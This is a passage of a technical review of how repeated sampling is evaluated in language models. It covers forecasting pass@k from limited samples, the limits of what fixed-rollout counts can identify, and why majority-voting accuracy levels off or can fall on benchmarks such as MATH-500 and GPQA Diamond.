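The method picks the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, then puts them into the failure rate formula above. It can handle problems with no correct samples. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, 41% of problems would produce no correct answer in four attempts, so a zero count is weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem.

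The formula also allows a different n for each problem, and Kazdan and colleagues use this to sample hard problems more. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest attempts. Whether an easy problem has a success rate of 0.25 or 0.75 hardly matters at large k, since the model will solve it either way. For a simpler estimator, they calculate that the ideal number of samples for a problem with success rate p is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1). For predicting pass@1000, this gives the most samples to problems with p around 1 in 2,000.

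The tests used existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. In one comparison, each method had 10,000 samples in total, or 50 to 100 per problem. The new method's predictions were closest to the true pass@k curves, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'.

A simulation separates the effects of fitting and sampling. The task was to predict pass@1000 on 64 problems from an average of four samples per problem. The figures are typical errors in percentage points, calculated from the reported mean squared errors.

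| Fitting method | Equal samples per problem | More samples on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binned success rates | 17 | 5 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the fitting. However, the simulation favors the new method because it drew success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and the uniform distribution is a Beta distribution. On the real data, the researchers found it hard to isolate the benefit of adaptive sampling. Adaptive sampling should help most when a few problems are hard and many are easy, and hardly at all when most are hard.

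The method also assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply to agents that learn from earlier failures. If the true success rates do not follow a Beta distribution, the forecast may remain wrong even with more data.

### What a fixed number of samples leaves open

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, September 2026) showed that no method can avoid such assumptions. With n samples per problem, an experiment measures the share of problems with each number of correct answers from 0 to n. The probability of each number is a polynomial of degree n in p, the chance that a single sample is correct. The shares therefore depend only on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across the problems, called the first n moments. Pass@k depends on the first k moments. The experiment supplies all of these when k is at most n. When k is larger, some are missing, and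 testing more problems with the same n does not supply them.

Two invented benchmarks show how much this can matter when n = 2. On benchmark A, the model never solves half the problems and solves each of the others with probability p = 0.5. On benchmark B, it always solves 10% of the problems and solves each of the others with p = 1/6.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with no correct sample out of two | 62.5% | 62.5% |
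| Problems with one correct sample | 25% | 25% |
| Problems with two correct samples | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Pass@20 | 50.0% | 97.7% |

Two samples per problem would not be enough to distinguish these benchmarks, even with a million problems. By Singh and Singh's method, any benchmark with these counts has a pass@20 between 50.0% and 97.7%, and A and B are at the two ends of that range. A third sample per problem would help distinguish them, because all three samples would be correct on 6% of A's problems and 10% of B's.

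A larger n does not remove the problem. Singh and Singh constructed two sets of success rates that produce identical counts with 64 samples per problem. For the first set, the failure rate falls as 1/(k+1), and for the second it eventually falls exponentially. So when k exceeds n, even the claim that a benchmark follows a power law is an assumption.

They then calculated how wide the range is on real data, using the 10,000-sample records that Brown and colleagues released for two Llama 3 models. The table gives the failure rate at 1,000 samples and the range consistent with the counts from 16 or 64 samples per problem.

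| Test and model | From 10,000 samples | Range from 16 | Range from 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 samples, the highest possible failure rate is between 1.5 and 2,600 times the lowest. The ranges from 64 samples, which look reassuring, assume that we know exactly what share of problems has each number of correct answers. Real benchmarks have a limited number of problems, which adds sampling error. A cruder interval that allows for this error, based only on the share of problems with no correct answer, typically ran from practically zero to 42% for the 8B model on MATH with 16 samples.

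The GSM8K range is narrow because a single problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000, accounts for almost all the remaining failures. Every other problem had a success rate above 0.2. This also makes the Beta-binomial forecast inaccurate, because a smooth distribution fitted to the easy problems assigns almost no probability to a very hard one. The forecast, fitted to 64 samples per problem, gave a failure rate of 0.001%, about 200 times too low. The error in coverage is only 0.2 percentage points, which is harmless for comparing models but serious for predicting rare failures. On the other three sets, the forecast failure rate was 6% to 43% above the best estimate.

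The 70B model gave no correct answer to 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 samples. The data cannot show whether those problems are very hard for the model or impossible. With the values that Brown and colleagues fitted for this model, their law gives 40% coverage at 10,000 samples and 63% at about five million. Singh and Singh recommend publishing any forecast with the range that the counts allow and a test on samples that the fit did not use.

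### How training changes the slope

All of these forecasts concern a fixed model, but further training changes the success rates and can change the slope of the curve too. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, studied this at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch with different amounts of computation. On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' set of Python problems, −log(pass@k) followed a power law in k, and the law was steeper for models with more training. With F as the amount of training computation, their joint law is

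log(−log pass@k) = u + v·log F + w·log k + z·log F·log k.

The constants u, v, w and z come from the fit. The slope with respect to log k is w + z·log F, so the last term lets the benefit of extra samples depend on training. Without that term, more training would lower the line on logarithmic axes but not change its slope. The researchers fitted the law to smaller training runs and to k of at most 32, then tested it on the remaining data. Its predictions of pass@k were off by 2.8 percentage points on average.

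Brown and colleagues' results agree only in part, because more computation does not seem to steepen the curve on every task. Their exponent b was larger for the biggest Pythia model than for the smallest on MATH, but it was the same for both Llama models on CodeContests.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) offers a possible mechanism in a model simple enough to solve with algebra. The learner is a linear regression that predicts a number for each problem. The correct number varies randomly around a central value, more on some problems than on others. The learner trains on one noisy answer for each of N problems. At test time it gets k tries, each against a fresh draw of the answer, and succeeds if any draw is close enough to its prediction. In language models, the attempts vary instead of the answer, but Levi argues that this difference does not affect the exponent.

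A problem can be hard because its answers are so spread out that few land near any prediction, or because the learner's prediction is far from their center. The failure rate is therefore the sum of two power laws in k. The first has an exponent that depends only on how the noise varies between problems, and the second has an exponent that grows as training reduces the learner's error. The term with the smaller exponent dominates at large k, so training steepens the curve until the second exponent exceeds the first. Further training can still lower the failure rate but no longer changes the slope. Levi concludes that a developer with a fixed budget should favor training while it still steepens the curve, and extra attempts after that.

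Levi checked the pattern in two experiments. The first used a linear layer trained to classify photographs, and measured noise by how much human labelers disagreed. The second used Flan-T5-small, a 2022 language model, trained on between 10 and 6,309 GSM8K solutions written by a larger model. In both, the slope rose with the amount of training data and then leveled off. This support is modest because the first experiment closely matches the theory's assumptions and the second uses a very small model. Levi also notes that a task might be simpler for a stronger model, which would change the limit. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which can affect pass@1 and pass@k at large k very differently.

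### More problems or more samples

Extra samples per problem are necessary for predicting pass@k at large k, but they are a poor way to measure ordinary accuracy. Bay and Yearick apply a formula that survey statisticians use for people from the same household, whose answers tend to be alike. For estimating a benchmark's mean accuracy, n samples on each problem are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent samples, each on a new problem. Here r is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, and it equals the variance of p across problems divided by m(1 − m), where m is the mean success rate. If every problem had the same p, r would be zero and every sample would count in full. If the model either always or never solved each problem, r would be one and a second sample would add nothing.

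As n grows, the value of the samples approaches 1/r. Using Brown and colleagues' records, Bay and Yearick estimated that r is between 0.41 and 0.61 for the two Llama models on GSM8K and MATH. At those values, 10,000 samples per problem are worth only about two. The correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems. When Bay and Yearick compared separate sessions with another Llama model, they found almost no further dependence between attempts at the same problem.

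The next table applies the formula to the 8B Llama on MATH, with a mean accuracy of 27% and r = 0.48.

| Problems | Samples per problem | Total samples | Standard error of the mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 128 | 3.9 points |
| 128 | 4 | 512 | 3.1 points |
| 128 | 10,000 | 1,280,000 | 2.7 points |
| 1,280 | 1 | 1,280 | 1.2 points |

When the problems represent a wider class, such as competition mathematics in general, testing ten times as many problems with one sample each gives a more precise result than drawing 10,000 samples on each of the original 128. It also takes a thousandth as many samples. If the aim is only to measure a model's accuracy on those 128 problems, differences in their difficulty add no error, and each additional sample continues to reduce the uncertainty.

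## Majority voting on MATH-500: why accuracy levels off

In Brown and colleagues' experiments, majority voting stopped improving at around 100 samples while coverage kept growing. Results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from MATH, follow the same pattern. A small Llama model found the correct answer at least once on 88% of the problems, but majority voting chose the correct answer on only 45%, and using more than about 64 samples barely raised that figure.

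### From samples to one answer

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about a 60-mile bike trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem asks for the distance between the stops. When PaLM-540B chose the most likely token at every position, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The method relies on the hypothesis that correct solutions agree on a final answer more often than wrong ones do.

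The procedure has five steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason before answering, and draw N solutions independently at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution. Wang and colleagues took the first number after the phrase "The answer is", which the examples in their prompt had led the model to use.
3. Merge answers that are equivalent but look different.
4. Count the votes for each answer.
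5. Return the answer with the most votes, using a fixed rule or a random choice to break ties.

The second and third steps can matter as much as the number of samples. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) describe a problem that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly as 11/2 in four samples and as 5.5 in nine. Their software did not recognize the two forms as equal, so it split the correct answer's 13 votes between two candidates.

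On MATH-500 as a whole, the same model scored 54.9% with nine votes using that software. Merging all the correct forms would have raised this to 55.8%. A cruder rule, which copied the last boxed expression without simplifying it, found no usable answer in 36.5% of the samples and gave an accuracy of 37.4%. With a variant of the model that nearly always boxed its answers, the two rules differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

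Evaluators must also decide whether to exclude unreadable answers from the vote or count them all as votes for one wrong answer. On one test with two options per question, Vicuna-13B, an older model, scored 68.3% when unreadable answers were excluded and 19.2% when they were counted.

Ties matter most when there are few samples. With two samples and a random tie-break, the vote is right with probability p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p, the same as a single sample, so voting needs at least three samples to help. Ties can still occur with many samples if the answers vary. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found ties in 7.5% of 50-sample votes on AIME problems, but only 0.8% on GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions have four options each.

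Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that voting helps models of very different strength. The table compares a majority vote over 40 samples on GSM8K with a single answer generated at temperature zero.

| Model | Single answer | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

They already noticed that accuracy soon leveled off, and suggested starting with five or ten samples to get most of the gain.

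### Why the vote settles on the most common answer

For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, each possible answer to a problem has some probability. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of independent samples grows. Suppose the most likely answer has a probability of 40% and the runner-up 30%. Once every share is less than 5 percentage points from its probability, the most likely answer has more than 35% of the votes and every other answer has less. With enough samples, the shares will almost certainly be that close, and the most likely answer will win the vote. The same argument works for a lead of any size.

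As the number of samples grows, accuracy on a single problem therefore tends to one if the model's most common answer is right and to zero if it is wrong. Average accuracy on a benchmark tends to the share of problems on which the most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes voting as a "mode amplifier" because it strengthens whichever answer is ahead.

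Accuracy with a few votes can be higher than the limit it approaches as the number of votes grows, so "ceiling" is slightly misleading. On the cookie problem, for example, accuracy is 25% with one vote and nearly zero with a thousand. Extra votes can lower overall accuracy on sets with many such problems, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports for hard science questions.

How quickly a problem settles depends on the gap γ between the probabilities of the top two answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that N votes return something other than the most common answer with probability at most

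(m − 1)·exp(−Nγ²/2),

where m is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, this guarantees 99% reliability after about 100 votes for a gap of 0.3, but only after about 920 for a gap of 0.1. The bound is cautious, and votes usually settle sooner, but the dependence on γ² explains the shape of the curve. Problems with a clear leader settle within a few dozen votes. The close ones take far longer, and on some of them the answer that eventually wins is wrong.

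### How an answer with 30% of the votes can win

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time. The next table gives the accuracy of the vote in two extreme cases, with ties broken at random.

| Votes | No two wrong samples agree | All wrong samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 54% | 16% |
| 9 | 82% | 10% |
| 17 | 98% | 4% |

If the wrong answers all differ, the correct answer wins a nine-sample vote when at least two samples are correct, which happens 80% of the time. A single correct sample produces a nine-way tie, and breaking such ties at random adds almost two percentage points to accuracy. If the wrong answers are all the same, the correct answer needs at least five of the nine votes, which it gets only 10% of the time.

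As on the cookie problem, if the model gives one wrong answer slightly more often than the correct one, majority voting will pick a wrong answer given enough samples.

### The measurement on MATH-500

To measure the limit, Bay and Yearick used logs that Hugging Face released in 2024. The logs contain 256 samples for each of the 500 problems, all generated by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.8.

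| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one sample | 27% |
| Problems with p above one half | 20% |
| Accuracy of voting, from about 64 samples | 45% |
| Coverage with 256 samples | 88% |

An answer with more than half the probability always wins the vote given enough samples, so 20 of the 45 percentage points come from problems that the model usually gets right. The other 25 points come from about 125 problems that it usually gets wrong, but where the correct answer is still more common than any single wrong answer. On a further 43% of problems, the correct answer appears in the pool but loses the vote.

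The variety of answers explains why so few problems have p above one half. Bay and Yearick summarize this variety with the effective number of answers, 1/Σq², where q is each answer's share and the sum is over all answers. Ten equally common answers give an effective number of ten, and rare answers add little. The cookie problem's eight samples contained five different answers, but the effective number is four because two answers were more common than the rest.

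On MATH-500, the median effective number of answers is about thirteen. When it is thirteen, Σq² = 1/13, so no single answer can have a share above √(1/13), or 28%. On about half the problems, therefore, the most common answer accounts for no more than roughly 28% of the samples. The correct answer can win the vote on these problems only because the errors are split among many wrong answers, each with a smaller share.

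This was a very small model, and voting levels off at a higher accuracy with stronger ones. On GSM8K, Bay and Yearick found that voting raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 77% to 87% and that of Llama 3 70B from 93% to 97%. Coverage was near 100% for both.

Accuracy still levels off early for recent reasoning models. Gui and colleagues calculated voting accuracy on 3,600 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and for gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. Increasing the number of votes from 9 to 17 raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. An answer can also still win without a majority of the votes. Across 104 combinations of recent models and tasks, voting with nine samples typically scored 5.8 points higher than a rule requiring more than half of the samples to be correct.

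A large share of the votes is only a rough sign that the winning answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve settings, but none was above 0.6.

Wrong answers can agree strongly because a particular question tends to lead the model to a particular mistake. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues estimated how often a model gave each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. They compared the simulations with real votes that had returned a wrong answer. For GPT-4.1 models, the simulations reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. For five newer open-weight models, they reproduced practically all of it.

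These results fit the convergence argument, which treats samples as independent draws from fixed answer probabilities. The unexplained part of GPT-4.1's results might come from sample collection, which was done differently for the open-weight models.

### What correctness records leave out

Many published logs record only whether each sample was right, which is enough to calculate pass@k but usually not voting accuracy. Gui and colleagues give the example of a pool of 20 samples, eight of them correct, from which a system draws nine at random and takes a vote.

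| | All 12 wrong samples agree | All 12 differ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct samples in the pool | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Pass@9 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Voting accuracy with nine samples | 20.5% | 97.8% |

There are C(20, 9) = 167,960 possible groups of nine. If the wrong samples all give the same answer, the correct answer wins in the 34,420 groups (20.5%) that contain at least five correct samples. If the wrong samples all differ, it wins in every group with at least two correct samples and ties in those with one. Gui and colleagues prove that the accuracy for any other pattern of errors always falls between these two cases.

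On SuperGPQA, with nine votes, correctness records alone left a range of 16 to 33 percentage points for each model's average accuracy. Two more facts narrowed it:

- The number of unreadable answers reduced the range to between 11 and 21 points. Without it, every wrong sample might have cast no vote at all, which would let a single correct sample win.
- The number of options for each question reduced the range further, to between 8 and 14 points. A question with ten options has at most nine wrong answers, so the errors can scatter only so far.

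Even with both facts, the records could not show whether 17 votes were better than nine on average, because the true gains were less than one point, far smaller than the remaining uncertainty.

This uncertainty disappears if the log includes a count for every answer. Gui and colleagues' method then averages the result of the vote over all groups of k samples without listing them one by one, much as the group-counting formula does for pass@k. For each possible number of correct votes, it counts the ways of choosing wrong samples so that no wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one. If the correct answer ties with t wrong ones, the group counts as 1/(t + 1) of a success. This calculation was usually faster than estimating the average from 2,000 random groups.

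### More varied samples

More votes cannot change the model's most common answer, so Bay and Yearick suggest changing how the model samples. They predict that sampling settings that produce more varied answers will raise the accuracy limit, but they did not test this. More variety could add correct answers that the model would otherwise miss, but it could also take votes from a correct answer that was already winning.

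Helcig and Jaggi (2026), in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models*, measured both effects on LLaDA-8B-Instruct. This model starts with a response of only blanks and fills them in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. They had it write ten responses at once. Before filling a blank in one response, their method lowered the score of every token that other responses already had in the same position, and lowered it more if several had it. They compared this method with raising the temperature, using 600 GSM8K problems.

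| Sampling method | One sample | Vote of ten | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6 | 53.4% | 54.5% | 63.2% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 52.0% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| Temperature 2.5 | 41.3% | 62.0% | 81.3% |
| Temperature 3.0 | 16.7% | 35.6% | 62.8% |
| Self-repulsion, temperature 0.6 | 56.2% | 73.1% | 86.8% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the ten responses mostly gave the same answer, so majority voting was barely more accurate than a single sample. Raising the temperature to 2.5 improved the vote's accuracy by more than seven points, even though individual samples became much less accurate. At 3.0, individual samples were so poor that the vote's accuracy collapsed. Self-repulsion added variety without this loss of accuracy.

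These gains are unusually large because the model filled in the whole response as a single block, which produces many near-copies. When the model generated the response in blocks of 32 tokens, which works better for it, self-repulsion raised majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 77.1% to 79.1% and coverage from 89.7% to 93.5%. On MATH, coverage rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but majority-vote accuracy stayed at about 40%.

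The results for individual problems show why self-repulsion improves majority-vote accuracy less than coverage. In a longer GSM8K run with 32-token blocks, it cut the share of problems with no correct sample from 13.0% to 6.7%, but it also cut the share with all ten samples correct from 55.5% to 41.3%. A correct answer with all ten votes can lose a few and still win, but one that drops from six votes to three can lose to a wrong answer with four. Self-repulsion changed the vote from wrong to right on 7.2% of problems and from right to wrong on 3.3%. Most of the corrections were on problems where the original wrong answers differed from one another. It was less successful when the samples agreed on one wrong answer.

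Greater variety did not stop accuracy from leveling off either.

| Samples | Ordinary vote | Ordinary coverage | Self-repulsion vote | Self-repulsion coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 87.9% | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| 20 | 76.4% | 89.8% | 79.4% | 95.5% |
| 32 | 76.5% | 90.9% | 79.4% | 96.3% |

Helcig and Jaggi also tried replacing the vote with other selectors, but none did better. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) had more success with a small model trained to rank the candidate answers. The model uses each answer's share of the votes, its length, its similarity to the other answers and the consistency of the reasoning behind it. On MATH-500, with samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ranking ten samples was as accurate as voting on 14. With 99 samples, ranking got 3.6% more problems right than voting.

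## Majority voting on science questions: when more votes lower accuracy

Extra votes eventually stopped helping on MATH-500, and on some multiple-choice tests they lower accuracy. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer 151 high-school physics questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They collected 400 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.1 and simulated votes of different sizes by drawing from those answers at random. Accuracy rose with the first few votes and then fell as they added more.

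Chen, Davis and colleagues explain that more votes can lower accuracy because the test mixes easy and hard questions. Extra votes help on easy questions, where the model's most common answer is right, and hurt on hard ones, where it is wrong. They classed 53% of the physics questions as easy and 47% as hard, so accuracy with unlimited votes would be about 53%. Accuracy can be higher with fewer votes if it nears 100% on the easy questions before it falls much on the hard ones.

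Accuracy also rose and then fell with more votes on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 factual claims to check. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 67% of the time on one easy claim. On a hard one, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers and discarded those it judged wrong before the vote, accuracy still rose and then fell on AVeriTeC, and it fell and then rose on the physics questions.

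### What two more votes change

The mechanism is easiest to see with two options, because every wrong vote then goes to the same answer and the correct answer needs more than half the votes. Suppose 2m + 1 votes are in and two more arrive. They can change the result only if the margin was a single vote. If the correct answer was one vote behind, two correct votes turn a loss into a win. If it was one vote ahead, two wrong votes do the reverse. Subtracting the probability of the second event from that of the first gives the change in accuracy:

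C(2m+1, m+1) · (p(1 − p))^(m+1) · (2p − 1)

Liu (2026) uses this formula in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* to work out every shape that a two-option voting curve can take. The last factor makes accuracy rise if p is above one half and fall if p is below it. The middle factor determines how long accuracy keeps changing. Because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards either end, accuracy levels off after a few votes when p is far from one half and keeps changing for longer when p is close to it.

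One of Liu's examples is a test on which 60% of the problems have p = 0.8 and 40% have p = 0.3.

| Votes | Problems with p = 0.8 | Problems with p = 0.3 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 63.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 62.4% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 61.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

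Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 9.6 points on the easy problems and lowers it by 8.4 on the hard ones. Weighted by the size of each group, that is a gain of 5.8 points and a loss of 3.4. As votes are added, the gains shrink faster than the losses because p(1 − p) is 0.16 for the easy problems and 0.21 for the hard ones. From five votes to seven, the loss is very slightly larger than the gain, and with more votes overall accuracy gradually falls back toward its single-vote level.

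For a test with two such groups, Chen, Davis and colleagues derived the best number of votes. If a share f of the problems has success rate p₁ and the rest have p₂, it is approximately

2 · log[f(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − f)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

The formula gives 6.0 for this example. This agrees with the table because an even number of votes, with ties broken at random, is exactly as accurate as one fewer vote.

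### One starting accuracy, five different curves

A model's accuracy with one vote is a poor predictor of how more votes will change it. Liu constructed five two-option tests on which a single vote is right 75% of the time. The accuracies below are calculated from the success rates.

| Success rates of the problems | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% at 0, 75% at 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
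| 33% at 0.25, 67% at 1 | 70.1% | 66.7% |
| 21% at 0.2, 21% at 0.6, 58% at 1 | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| 30% at 0.4, 70% at 0.9 | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| 51% at 0.51, 49% at 1 | 75.4% | 100% |

On the third test, accuracy is lowest at five votes and later rises above its starting level, whereas on the fourth it peaks at five votes and ends below its starting level. An evaluator who tested no more than five votes would recommend the wrong policy for larger numbers of votes on both tests.

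Liu also gives a condition that guarantees a curve never falls. At every distance from one half, there must be at least as many problems above as below, so there must be at least as many at 0.7 as at 0.3. The 60/40 example fails this condition because it has problems at 0.3 but none at 0.7. A curve can still rise if the condition is not met. For example, if half the problems are at 0.7, a tenth at 0.2 and the rest at 1, nothing offsets the problems at 0.2, but the accuracy gained on the larger group at 0.7 is always greater than the accuracy lost on those at 0.2.

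The accuracy curve can also change direction many times. Liu describes a population of problems divided into groups, where the chance that a single sample is correct gets ever closer to one half from group to group, alternating above and below it. As accuracy on each group levels off, the next group reverses the overall trend, and this continues forever. The rises and falls total at most 50 percentage points. A real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so its curve must eventually settle into one direction, though perhaps only after an impractical number of votes.

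These results are exact only for questions with two options. With four options, the value of p above which voting helps depends on how the errors are spread. It is 25% if the three wrong options are equally likely, and 50% if all the errors fall on one option.

### A preregistered test on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. The wrong options are written to be plausible, which makes voting more likely to go wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (August 2026), Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models at a temperature of 0.7. For each question, Bahuguna compared the chance that a single sample is right with the chance that a vote of 64 is.

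Bahuguna explored 47 of the questions first, then publicly fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analyzing the other 151. The main prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of those 151. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of them with Qwen2.5-7B and 65.6% with Llama-3-8B. The next table covers all 198 questions.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
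| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average, because the losses were mostly smaller than the gains. A question can lose no more than its single-sample success rate, so one the model answers correctly 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points. A question where the correct answer is the most common, at 40%, can gain up to 60. Suppose a model answers six questions on a test correctly 10% of the time and the other four 60% of the time, and its errors on the first six are concentrated on one wrong option. With unlimited votes, accuracy falls to 0% on those six and rises to 100% on the other four, which raises the average from 30% to 40%.

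The headline percentages therefore count a drop from 3% to zero the same as a drop of 47 points. They show how often more votes lower accuracy, but average accuracy is more useful to someone who cares about the number of right answers. Even by that measure, voting did not help Qwen on the 151 confirmatory questions, where accuracy was 31.8% with one sample and with 64.

Both models date from 2024. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen's results are the stronger evidence. Voting lowered Qwen's accuracy on 67% of the chemistry questions, 50% of the physics questions and 37% of the 19 biology questions.

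GPQA Diamond had the mixture of easy and hard questions that Chen, Davis and colleagues used to explain why accuracy can fall as votes are added. For each model, success rates varied far more between questions than chance would produce. Yet Qwen's average accuracy on the confirmatory questions stayed within about half a point across all vote sizes and did not fall with more votes. A mixture makes a fall possible, but whether accuracy actually falls depends on the exact balance of success rates.

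### Deciding when to vote

A system could try to vote only on the questions where voting helps. Choosing the best number of votes for each question, using the answer key, would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. Part of that gain is luck, because the same samples were used both to choose the number of votes and to measure accuracy. Bahuguna estimates the realistic gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 percentage points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

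Two gates that don't use the answer key recovered almost none of what voting had missed. The agreement gate drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if it had at least 75% of the votes; otherwise, it used a vote of 64 samples. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% when always voting with 64 samples. It used fewer samples, averaging 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

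Agreement among samples was a poor predictor of correctness. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the leading answer was correct on 52.5% of questions. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than when its samples were most divided. The gate also could not avoid a vote on questions where the model repeats one mistake, because both branches return the most common answer among their samples. When eight samples largely agree, 64 will usually give the same answer.

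The other gate used entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It drew four samples and accepted their most common answer if average entropy was low. This did no better than using a fixed number of votes. A typical solution had about 600 tokens, and only one was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

Bahuguna then compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely option, at the answer token alone. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the model was extremely confident, with median odds of more than 700 million to one in favor of the chosen letter. The reasoning apparently determines the letter before the model writes it. Across different questions, high confidence was slightly more common in correct samples than in wrong ones. Bahuguna found no detectable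 difference between correct and wrong samples for the same question, which is the comparison that matters for voting.

Predicting the best number of votes from a few samples has not worked reliably either. Chen, Davis and colleagues' formula picked the right number on all 15 of their simulated tests, but it used success rates estimated from 1,000 simulated calls. Bahuguna built a version that used 4, 8 or 16 samples per question and at first reported that it beat a simple baseline at 4 and 8. Bahuguna withdrew the claim after repeating the comparison with 20 random seeds, where the advantage held for only 8 seeds with 4 samples and 14 seeds with 8 samples.

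A gate can still be worth using to save computation. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, which are small enough to run on a phone or laptop, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. They compared a majority vote over five answers with a single answer at temperature zero. They ran each model at normal precision and in a compressed 4-bit form, for a total of eight combinations of model, precision and test.

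Majority voting corrected a wrong answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. It raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations. With the compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%.

These losses have a partly different cause from those on GPQA. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes, so the samples were scattered and a small chance difference could decide the result. In 42% to 67% of the harmful cases, the correct answer was among the five samples but lost the vote.

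Yang and colleagues' gate starts with the temperature-zero answer and triggers a vote only if signals such as the token probabilities suggest that voting would help. Depending on the model and precision, it skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and cut total computation by 36% to 79%. It kept an estimated 98% to 99% of the accuracy of always voting, but the lower bounds of the confidence intervals range from 76% to 86%. The learned gate mainly saved computation, whereas a perfect gate would have been more accurate than always voting for every combination of model and precision.

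Weighting votes by confidence is an alternative to skipping them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests seven weighting methods on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain voting gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. In one model, a confidence signal based on the probability of the answer tokens was higher for correct answers when the reasoning stage was off, but higher for wrong answers when it was on.

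### Overriding the vote

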